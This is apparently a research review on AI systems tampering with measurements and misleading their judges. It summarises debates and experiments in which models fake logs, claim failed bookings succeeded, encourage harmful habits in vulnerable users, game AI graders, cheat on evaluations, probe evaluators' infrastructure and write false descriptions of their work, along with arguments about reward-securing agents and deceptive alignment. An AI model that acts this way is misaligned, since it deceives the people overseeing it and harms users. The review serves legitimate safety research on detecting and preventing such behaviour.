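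Some plans for correcting AI systems rely on signals that the systems could influence. *"The Era of Experience" Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem* quotes one such plan and argues that it won't work. Under the plan, agents learn from measurements of their environment, and feedback on users' satisfaction adjusts the reward function, which is meant to help correct misalignment. In the shop, a system that can fake satisfied customers could also fake the evidence that it needs no correction.

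Christiano expects small versions of sensor tampering and considers them "not a big deal". He made what he called a wild guess that, if developers keep using roughly the techniques of 2022, there is a 40% chance that tampering becomes a significant problem, meaning one that seriously reduces the usefulness of AI. He saw some good news in that prospect, because researchers would have a concrete problem to work on. The 40% is not his estimate of permanent disaster, which would also require people to patch the problem badly and the systems that survived the patching to be capable of permanent damage.

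### Would businesses put up with it?

Edelman objected that businesses would have to ignore the danger Christiano was describing. He could imagine that a few researchers might raise the alarm while everyone else saw things going well, or that companies might accept that the danger was real but carry on for fear of losing to competitors. Either way, he argued, the systems would have to hide their tampering almost perfectly, or some of the damage would come to light, hurt the companies that use them and alarm people. He thought hiding it that well would be very difficult even for a superhuman AI.

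Christiano agreed with much of this. He thought that tampering serious enough to be risky would almost certainly affect profits, and he didn't expect systems to be very good at it until training made them so. But he pointed out that companies can often remove such a problem quickly by fine-tuning the model, or giving it a little more training. Companies acting in their own interest would then choose the very patch he was worried about. He thought they would probably adopt a technical solution if someone found a fairly easy one. Otherwise, he expected the advantage to go to organisations willing to rely on patches, many of them reasoning that someone else would do it anyway. He thought the problem would be much harder if it required a good regulatory response.

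Edelman's objection gives companies a reason to act against the tampering they discover, but less reason to pay for a deeper solution once the visible incidents have stopped.

Another participant, Leo Gao, doubted that warnings would change many minds. He said researchers had already observed reward hacking, and each new example persuaded only a few people. He compared the situation to climate change, which major polluters have been slow to act on despite decades of measurements. Edelman replied that climate change is hard to address because the polluters don't bear the costs. He thought a misaligned AI was more like a disloyal employee or shoddy accounting, which companies spend money to prevent. He conceded that Gao's argument would be convincing if nearly all the costs fell on others, but said he was very unsure whether they would.

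Gao expected the main harm to fall on society. In his scenario, AI systems start doing things like accounting fraud. Companies find that punishing the fraud in training makes it stop, regulators require everyone to use the same method, and failures decline everywhere. But the systems have only learned to appear safe. They gradually take over more of the economy, until they control enough of it to cause a catastrophe. Gao compared this to the overuse of antibiotics, where each decision makes sense on its own.

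If the shop's system suppresses the error log, the shop loses customers and has a reason to investigate. If the system hides a leak of card numbers, most of the losses fall on customers and banks, who may never trace them back to the shop. Edelman's argument is much stronger in the first case. Even a company that would bear all the losses from a disaster may not prevent it if earlier rounds of training have removed the warnings.

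Christiano also thought there was a good chance things would work out. He said that if people were well organised, they could probably test whether models had really stopped tampering or would still seize control if they got a decisive opportunity. But he found it easy to imagine people failing to reach a clear answer, let alone agree on one.

### When the same thing happens across an economy

Edelman asked whether this was essentially the scenario in Christiano's *Another (Outer) Alignment Failure Story*, which it closely resembles. In the story, people train AI systems by rating the results of their actions, and the systems learn to take actions that people will rate highly. Economic growth accelerates as AI does more of the work. Now and then, something that looked good turns out to be bad. For example, an AI invests its unsuspecting owner's money in what it has recognised as a Ponzi scheme,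 a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money.

Everyone in the story knows about this type of failure, and many people work on it, but nobody finds a general solution. Instead they build better sensors and reward functions and add more checks and balances, which help for a time. But AI does a growing share of all the work, and people's ability to measure the results can't keep up indefinitely. Eventually the systems can make every sensor give misleading readings. People can no longer tell whether the world is going well or only appears to be, and they end up dead or powerless.

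This outcome depends on researchers failing to find a way to make AI systems aim at real results, and on companies and governments expanding the use of AI anyway. It would be much less likely if researchers found a way or if companies and governments stopped expanding AI's use until they did.

As a defence, Barak suggested dividing the work, as ordinary companies already do. One AI would write the code, another would look for bugs in it, and each proposed feature would have to improve a measure that people understand, such as the speed of the website. Christiano agreed that people would probably build systems like this, and he was fairly optimistic that they could keep working beyond human ability. But he worried about what would happen when the AIs know far more than their supervisors. He compared it to people with no knowledge of software overseeing the senior engineers who are building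 Amazon, when the engineers care only about looking good that day. He argued that companies get good results from experts because they build trust in them over long periods, not because a layperson can settle a dispute between two of them.

Christiano said he could accept a 75% chance that none of this turns out to be a problem with current methods. He disagreed with an estimate of 90% but found it plausible, and he thought 99% would be hard to defend.

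Edelman also asked why tampering would cause major problems after AI systems had taken power if it had caused none before, unless the systems cooperated or didn't care about each other's tampering. Elsewhere in the discussion, Christiano described how they might cooperate. If the most effective systems all have long-term goals and can all get what they want together, people should expect to face them as a group. Systems that each care only about their own reward might fit this description, since one system's high score needn't lower another's.

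### An agent that secures its own reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reach a more extreme conclusion that doesn't depend on anyone patching anything. They consider an idealised agent that must learn its goal from its observations. If people send it a large reward whenever some feature of the world satisfies them, the agent may conclude that either that feature or the sending of the reward itself satisfied them. No observation can refute the second hypothesis. BoMAI's designers had encountered a version of this problem with the number in the computer's memory.

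These invented figures show why an agent might act on the second hypothesis even if it starts out thinking it unlikely. Suppose the shop's agent gets a reward of 0.7 an hour from honest work and thinks there is a 10% chance that its reward is whatever number appears in the score file. It can test this by writing a 1 in the file, which will get it 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. The test has an expected reward of 0.1, which is 0.6 less than an hour of honest work, so an agent that cares only about the present hour would not run it. But if the hypothesis is true, the agent can get an extra 0.3 in every later hour. At a 10% chance, that is an expected gain of 0.03 an hour, which makes up for the lost 0.6 after 20 more hours.

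If the file really does determine the reward, the test will succeed, whatever the shop's owners meant the number to represent. (The example ignores the risk that someone catches the agent and shuts it down.)

An agent that controls its own reward still has to keep that control. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that people or accidents will take it away, the agent can expect about 1,000 years of full reward. Reducing the risk to 1 in 10,000 raises that to about 10,000 years. More protection always increases the expected reward, and protection takes energy and materials. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI Could Present a Serious Danger to Humans*, Cohen and his colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving them none for things like growing food. The agent could harm people without being hostile to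 them, by using resources they need to survive.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) repeat the conclusion in stronger terms, writing that if an agent can preserve itself and tamper with its reward, doing both is the best way to maximise reward. They cite the 2022 paper for this claim, and Cohen is an author of both papers, so it is not independent support. They also describe the likelihood of such catastrophes as unknown, and argue for caution because the harm would be so severe.

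The argument assumes that the agent learns its goal from the rewards it observes, plans ahead to get more of them, and can interfere with how they arrive. Critics mainly dispute the claim that advanced AI systems will try to maximise reward at all. *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, discusses this objection and an analogy to evolution. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but people want many things that have little to do with that. Similarly, training with rewards might produce a system that cares about writing good code and not about the number in the file.

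Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* (2022) examines a related assumption, that superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed. It addresses the general argument that AI threatens human survival, but it is relevant here because a system that doesn't pursue goals would also have no reason to secure its reward. These objections concern whether the systems developers train will resemble the idealised agent, and they don't affect the reasoning about that agent itself.

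### What else permanent harm requires

An outcome objective alone gives an agent a reason to tamper only while the measurements run, which in the shop is an hour. Over one hour, a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 is only about 1 in 9 million, so the agent would gain almost nothing by using the world's energy to protect its reward. It might still do permanent damage by accident, for example by deleting the only copy of the order records to remove the failed ones. But it would have no reason to prevent people from discovering the damage the next day.

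A system generally needs a goal that extends months or years ahead to resist correction for that long. Retraining on late discoveries or using an outcome objective that measures results over years could produce such a goal. But developers may find it hard to train systems on such long tasks. In the discussion of *Some Thoughts on Risks from Narrow, Non-Agentic AI*, one participant expects developers to train reasoning skills on tasks with quick feedback and then apply those skills to longer ones. The participant sees little reason why systems that understand the world in detail would then be strongly biased towards goals that are easy to measure.

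Christiano described another way that long-term goals could arise, called deceptive alignment. A system might happen to acquire a long-term goal during training, then protect it by performing well so that training doesn't change it. Christiano guessed that there was a 25% chance of this becoming a serious problem, soon enough to matter and resistant to simple solutions. But a system could hide a long-term goal this way whether it was trained on outcomes or on a reviewer's approval, so the 25% estimate is no reason to think that one objective is safer than the other.

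Edelman found deceptive alignment plausible but speculative. He expected a system with a suitable short-term goal to perform better than a deceptive one, because it can learn what works from many rounds of training, while a deceptive system has to work out how to perform well by reasoning within each round. He also thought deceptive alignment would have to happen almost every time to undermine his and Barak's position, since otherwise people could use the systems that weren't deceptive. Christiano agreed that the situation would be much better if it happened only sometimes, but warned that people might not be able to tell which systems were deceptive. He added that if the systems that simply pursued reward kept tampering, people might reject them and choose the deceptive ones because they seemed to work.

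A system with only short-term goals could also do permanent harm if it had enough power. Sam Marks gave the example of an AI that writes long-term business plans, but whose real aim is to lower the number in one memory address before its current session ends. It can usually do this best by writing a good plan. Like BoMAI, it has no reason to scheme for power in advance, but if its ordinary work leaves it with enough resources, it may be able to seize the computers it runs on and change the number directly. Short-term approval training would not rule this out, because an approval score is also a number in a computer.

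Barak and Edelman thought AI systems were unlikely to overpower people who have AI systems of their own. In their view, the world is so chaotic that greater intelligence brings diminishing returns as plans extend further into the future, so even an AI with harmful long-term goals would probably have no great advantage over people assisted by short-term AI. Vanessa Kosoy replied that resources and technology can keep accumulating over long periods, which leaves plenty of room for better planning to help. Christiano thought an AI could be dangerous with no more than human-level ability at long-term planning, because it could use its superior short-term skills to stop people from discovering its mistakes. Barak and Edelman's defence also requires that people can trust their short-term AI assistants, but an outcome objective gives those assistants a reason to tamper with the evidence people would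 use to check them.

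## How well can AI systems mislead those who judge them?

Cohen expected a team of people to become harder to fool with each round of tinkering, while Turner expected capable systems to get better at fooling them. Neither had data on how often judges accept bad work. Researchers have since collected some on paid raters, members of the public and AI models that grade other models.

### Paid raters with a time limit

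In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first experiments to measure how well AI systems can mislead human judges. They trained two small language models to win approval and had people judge each model's work before and after the training.

One model answered questions about long passages. It chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote programs. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

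The researchers tried two reward models for the questions. They trained a general one on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing AI answers, and a task-specific one on people's evaluations of arguments about such passages. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This imitated the students, who had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

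| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. After the task-specific training, raters were wrong more than half the time.

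The students spent slightly longer checking the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the faulty programs had become harder to read, so the students relied on their tests, and the programs often passed all of them. On the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. The trained version was also less likely to contradict itself within an argument.

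The reading task has a serious problem, though. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut the passages very short during training. In 86–88% of examples, the shortened passage didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passage, so they couldn't be used to check whether an answer was correct. The trained model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. Wen's team told the critics that the limited information was a deliberate part of a realistic set-up, but the original paper doesn't mention it.

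The critics then reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and giving both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the passage again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human part of the study. They also found that about 30% of the problem descriptions in the programming task were cut off because they were too long for the model's input, but they didn't rerun that task. So the raters' error rates still show that an AI's arguments can fool motivated people who have little time, but they are much weaker evidence that ordinary approval training produces such arguments. The rerun suggests that a model is more likely to learn to bluff when it can't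 earn the reward honestly.

### Explanations that people can't check

Wen's evaluators could at least consult the passage or run the code. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied what happens when people have no way to check. They recruited high school graduates to judge an AI's answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people and saw a different kind of explanation.

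People who saw only the answers accepted 61% of the right ones and about 53% of the wrong ones (calculated from the published accuracy figures). When a second model added an argument that the answer was correct, people accepted 75% of the right answers and about 58% of the wrong ones. When it argued both for and against the answer, people accepted 68% of the right answers and about 47% of the wrong ones.

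Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. Their data are slightly more favourable to the explanations, since acceptance rose more for right answers than for wrong ones. But each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of five points could easily be chance. The benefit of hearing both sides is the more interesting result, and experiments with AI judges give it some support.

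People may also extend trust from one answer to the next. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an AI adviser with a helpful record became more persuasive, while a human adviser with a similar record did not. Human advisers benefited most clearly from being right. In the shop, a system that had correctly explained 20 easy changes might more easily mislead people about the twenty-first.

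### Training on the feedback of vulnerable users

Developers can also train a system on feedback from its users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already undergone safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings.

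In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the model badly when it admitted the error. After a few rounds of training, it claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

In another setting, which resembled therapy, some users wanted encouragement for harmful habits, such as drug use, and rewarded the model for giving it. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Honest feedback from the majority didn't protect these users, because the model could get the highest total score by treating the two groups differently.

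The researchers tried to fix the problem by having another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. This shift in how the model manipulated its judge resembles what Christiano feared with tampering, that patching would replace crude forms with ones that are harder to notice. Mixing in ordinary safety data helped little, even when it made up 75% of the training examples.

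No real people took part in the experiment, so it can't show how common such users are or how easily a model would recognise them. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful replies. They also point out that models usually have no information about the paid rater who will judge their work, and so can't adapt to that rater's weaknesses. A model judged by the same shop reviewer every day, however, could adapt to that reviewer.

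### Persuading people in conversation

Wen's and Williams's models were small, and much more capable systems have since argued with far more people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell people whether they were talking to a human or an AI. They compared the changes in these ratings with those of people who had chatted about a neutral topic.

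The AI systems, which included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, moved opinions by about 13 points. The human persuaders all did worse:

- 132 ordinary participants from an online research platform moved opinions by 4.7 points.
- 19 professional canvassers moved them by 6.9 points.
- 87 people who had done well in a persuasion tournament moved them by 7.2 points.
- 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points.

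The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing, and the best of them could win £1,000.

The researchers then invited the debaters back for coaching, and 43 accepted. Over two four-hour sessions, they could practise against the AI, see which of their earlier conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. They improved by 1.0 point, which could have been due to chance, and the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead.

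The gap between the AI and the coached debaters closed when the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. With these limits, the estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way.

The limits reduced the number of factual claims the AI made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all groups of persuaders, human and AI, those who made more claims persuaded more, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's sense that the persuader had made things up, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

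This suggests a simple precaution for the shop: limiting the length of the system's explanations. The benefit would be modest, because the restricted AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world after eight hours of coaching.

In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence. The AI increased it by about 21 pence. So the AI could change what people did as well as what they told a researcher, at least when little was at stake. (Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted people again months later.)

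Some of this was rational persuasion with accurate facts rather than manipulation. In experiments at Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues tried to separate manipulative tactics from their effects. They tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India on questions of public policy, investment and health.

Some participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. Others talked to a model with the same goal that was told not to deceive. A third group read cards that favoured one side. In the policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when not told to.

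More manipulation didn't reliably bring more success. On policy, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, but they didn't differ significantly from each other. On investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening beliefs people already held, but not at reversing them. On health, it reversed more beliefs than the other version, which was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in people's beliefs and behaviour, while disparaging other groups was correlated with more change in belief. These correlations come from one set of conversations, and the researchers didn't correct them for multiple comparisons.

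The AI persuaders in Hackenburg's experiments got their advantage by making many factual claims, some of them false. This looks much more respectable than using manipulative phrases, so counting such phrases is a poor way to measure how dangerous a persuader is.

### AI models that grade other models

When the judge is a machine, researchers can track the grade and the quality of the work separately over hundreds of rounds. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and science questions. An AI judge scored each answer against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. Three stronger models, not used in the training, checked the judge's decisions.

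With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the grades rose sharply while the scores from three stronger models levelled off. Among the rubric items for which the trained model had just begun to receive credit, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65% by the end in medicine, and from 63% to 75% in science. GPT-4o-mini gave credit, for example, when an answer met half of a two-part requirement or touched on the right topic without making the required point.

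A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, did much better. The rejected share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The growing exploitation that Turner predicted appeared only with the weak judge, although training lasted just a few hundred steps.

Even the strong judge couldn't make up for a bad rubric. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to those from before the training, but when Mahmoud and colleagues asked strong models to compare the answers without the rubric, the models preferred the earlier ones. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. Longer answers with more claims scored well on the rubric, much as conversations with more claims had changed more minds.

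It is usually hard to say exactly which weakness a model has exploited, since judges have many. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by planting the weakness themselves. They added a bonus to an ordinary AI judge's grade:

training score = ordinary grade + 0.5 if the answer has the planted feature

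The feature could be self-praise, for example, or certain words. In six of eight set-ups, the model learned to collect the bonus while the ordinary grade fell or stalled. This began between step 68 and step 478. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the model scored 42.8 before any training and 47.4 after training with the ordinary grade. After training with the bonus for self-praise, it scored 36.1, even though its training score had gone up.

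In the other two set-ups, the model never exploited the bonus. A weakness does no harm in training if the model doesn't stumble on it, and Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, worked out how to predict which ones it will find. They studied judges that sometimes accept nonsense as the answer to a maths problem, such as a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". Their prediction uses a simple product:

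rewarded bluffs per step = answers per step × how often the model writes the bluff × how often the judge accepts it

Suppose a model writes 256 answers per step. It writes a bracket 2% of the time, and the judge accepts 60% of those, which gives about 3.1 rewarded bluffs per step. It writes "Thought process:" 0.5% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of those, which gives about 1.2. The formula predicts that the model will exploit the bracket first, even though the judge accepts "Thought process:" at a higher rate.

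The model exploited a bluff in 12 of the 36 main training runs, and in all 12 the formula correctly identified the one it exploited first. Choosing the bluff that the judge accepted most often would have been right in only six. But these bluffs almost never occurred naturally, and the model exploited none of them unless the researchers added examples to its earlier training.

All 12 cases involved hard problems. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem, and if the judge accepts a fraction q of them, each accepted answer gets a boost of

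√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

A bluff's boost is about 2.5 if it is the only one of the eight answers that the judge accepts, but about 0.5 if it is one of six accepted. A bluff therefore gains most when the model can rarely find the right answer, which fits what happened when Wen's model had to answer questions about passages it had barely seen.

### Giving the judge an opponent to listen to

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an idea similar to the two-agent version of BoMAI, in which the agents oppose each other, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a model to solve maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge didn't have the correct answers, but the researchers did, so they could see when the judge made mistakes.

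When the judge worked alone, the model soon learned to exploit it, and rewards rose while the share of correct solutions fell. In the debate version, a copy of the same model criticised each solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times, and if six votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Debate kept the judge's decisions accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy was also slightly higher, at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the higher peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked or know when to stop training.

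But the critic could manipulate the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers had to limit criticisms to 150 words, which also left less room for good criticisms. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton's team discusses, solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. So adding an opponent can protect a judge, but someone still has to check that the opponent isn't misleading the judge.

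### From changing an opinion to approving bad work

The shop needs to know how often its reviewer would approve a faulty checkout page. None of these experiments measured quite that, and the persuasion studies are further from it than their size suggests, because a person can move 13 points towards a policy without making a mistake or changing sides. The closest figure in Hackenburg's experiments is that 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders. That is a large effect, but it concerns questions with no agreed answer, whereas the shop's reviewer can test the checkout page by placing two orders for the last item.

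Wen's experiment shows how much this advantage depends on time. The students could run the programs, but they still accepted nearly half of the faulty ones the model wrote after training. The evaluators on the reading task could look up any claim, but they had three minutes for a passage that would take roughly 15 to read at an ordinary pace. A reviewer with an afternoon for each change should do better than either group, and a tired user who has already approved 50 commands that day will probably do worse.

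Being able to mislead people is also different from being inclined to do it. Hackenburg's and Akbulut's teams told capable models to persuade, so their results show what such models can do when asked. In the training experiments, nobody told the model to mislead its judge, so those experiments are better evidence about inclination. But most of them used small models, and several relied on simulated users or weaknesses that the researchers planted. Kenton's baseline comes closest to showing both, because a fairly capable model learned, without being told to, to exploit mistakes that its judge already made. The judge was a weaker AI, though, and a person might not have made the same mistakes.

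Prompting results may understate how persuasive AI systems can become. Hackenburg's persuaders followed written instructions and could not learn from whether they had changed someone's mind. A system trained for approval can learn from its results, because it receives feedback on what the judge liked after every attempt.

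## Which failure is harder to notice?

The two sides disagree about which failure goes unnoticed for longer (the t in the harm formula), and both have a plausible case.

### What each failure leaves behind

Suppose the shop's system has stopped its error log from recording failed orders. The bank still has a list of payments, and the warehouse has a list of parcels. If 400 customers paid and 380 parcels went out, anyone who compares the lists can find the 20 missing orders without reading a line of code. Some of the 20 customers will also phone. To hide the missing orders, the system has to corrupt every record that people might compare with the log.

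A reviewer who believed a bluff gets no sign that anything is wrong, because a mistaken belief about the checkout page feels the same as a correct one. He closes the file, the shop marks the change as reviewed, and people are less likely to check it again. When Wen's trained models misled their raters, the researchers could count the mistakes only because they had the correct answers.

The opposing argument is that tampering damages the tools people would use to notice it, while a bluff leaves them working. If the reviewer approves a faulty page because of a bluff, an accurate log will show failed orders the same afternoon. The bluff also stays on file, because the system had to write that it ran a certain test, and a second reviewer can ask to see the result. If the system tampers with the log by leaving out an entry, a second reviewer has no such record to check.

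People discover a bluff quickly if the work fails where they can see it, as a broken checkout page does. But if the work is a forecast for 2040, or a faulty argument that a chemical is safe over a lifetime of exposure, the judge's opinion may be the only assessment anyone has for years.

Both arguments also rely on checks that are independent of each other. Suppose a system can convincingly fake any one record 90% of the time. If it has to fake ten records kept by different organisations, it succeeds with all ten about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If all ten are in one database that it can edit, its chance is back to about 90%. Similarly, if each reviewer misses a certain bluff 60% of the time, five independent reviewers all miss it about 8% of the time, but five copies of the same AI judge may all miss it for the same reason.

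### How often people catch models cheating

The security company Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the rate at 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked last at 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

Such rates count only the cheating that testers recognised. They also include cheating other than measurement tampering, such as looking up the answer. But they come from settings where people keep a full record of what the model did, and those settings are a good place to test the claim that tampering leaves traces.

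The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking exercises in which they must find a hidden string of characters within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined for cheating tried to cheat at least sometimes. Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable test, because they didn't consistently admit what they had done. They described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI found the attempts by having an AI monitor read the full sequence of reasoning and actions, and people also reviewed transcripts.

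One of AISI's exercises was impossible because AISI had set it up incorrectly. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. This attempt at tampering left traces in a system the model didn't control and set off an ordinary security alert, which didn't depend on anyone's insight into the model. AISI adds that the attempt could have succeeded if its infrastructure had been less secure.

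AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, its published results contain no undetected cheating. No evaluator can make a stronger claim, because undetected cheating looks like success.

A trace is also useful only if someone reads it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit by the security company Dreadnode of 1,518 attempts at hacking tasks by 22 models. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found far less: one found cheating in 3.4% of successful attempts, and the US standards institute, NIST, found it in 0.3% of logs. People at NIST confirmed each case that its transcript-review tool found, but NIST warned that the tool might miss some.

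The earlier audits may have covered better-behaved models, and NIST's figure is a share of all logs rather than of passes. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that an auditor can already have the evidence of tampering and overlook most of it. Dreadnode also tried telling the models not to cheat. The strictest instructions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test infrastructure.

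Evaluators can measure cheating without recognising it. NIST describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that no honest solution could pass. Any model that passes one has cheated, even if its code looks innocent. Some leading models cheated in most cases. The shop could do something similar by occasionally asking for a result it knows is unattainable and checking whether the system reports success.

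However, models may behave differently if they recognise the trap. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one task fell from 34% to 7% when an added line told it that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work covered only that task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

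In the same tests, false descriptions written by Fable 5.2 nearly hid its cheating. Automatic graders had correctly flagged some of the model's solutions as cheating, but when peralice skimmed them, the descriptions made the graders look mistaken, and peralice was ready to overrule them. The numbers in the descriptions differed slightly from those in the code, and the differences changed what the solutions did. Both the descriptions and the code were on record, though, and comparing them exposed the problem.

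Outside the laboratory, people mostly learn about failures from users. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving, which an AI classifier sorted into overlapping categories. These include 622 reports of destructive actions, 328 of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), 87 of faked metrics and 45 of tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the reports, and they are weak evidence of how common each failure is. Users can miss a faked metric or a flattering answer much more easily than a deleted folder.

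### Looking inside the model for tampering

If a system has corrupted every available record, people might still find evidence in the system itself. In 2023, Roger and colleagues built four sets of test cases for this idea, including the vault and the stories about auditors. The researchers, not an AI, wrote the false readings into the examples so that they would know the right answers.

Each set has a trusted part and an untrusted part. The trusted situations are simple enough for people to be sure that nobody has tampered, so good measurements mean a good result. The untrusted situations are more complicated, and good measurements sometimes accompany a bad result. In one set, the measurements are a program's test results, and the task is to tell whether the program is correct. The trusted programs in that set have four lines or fewer. In the shop, the trusted part would be small changes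 that the reviewer fully understands.

A detector then has to tell real successes from fakes among the untrusted cases in which every measurement is good. It may learn from the measurements, but it never sees the true results for the untrusted cases, just as the shop wouldn't. Its score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

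Most of the detectors used a language model trained to predict the measurements. To predict that a vault without a diamond will pass all three checks, the model has to pick up on whatever fooled the checks. The researchers looked for signs of this by applying a probe, a simple classifier, to the model's internal activity.

The researchers trained one probe to tell failed tampering from trusted cases. If someone fakes the vault's shine but not its hardness, the measurements disagree, so people know that something odd has happened even if they can't say what. The researchers then applied the probe to cases where all the measurements agreed, hoping that successful tampering would look similar to failed tampering inside the model.

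The new techniques beat simple methods on most of the four sets, but did worse than a detector trained on the true answers. On the stories, this detector was nearly perfect, so the difference between real and fake success could be learned. The probe trained on inconsistent cases did best among the methods trained without the answers, but was far from perfect, and some simpler methods scored below 0.5. On the program-checking set, the new techniques did worse than the simple ones. That set was the closest to a problem developers expected to face soon, but it was also very hard for the models, and it contained no failed tampering that left strong evidence.

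This approach works better if systems sometimes tamper clumsily, because the probe can learn little from a system that fakes either everything or nothing.

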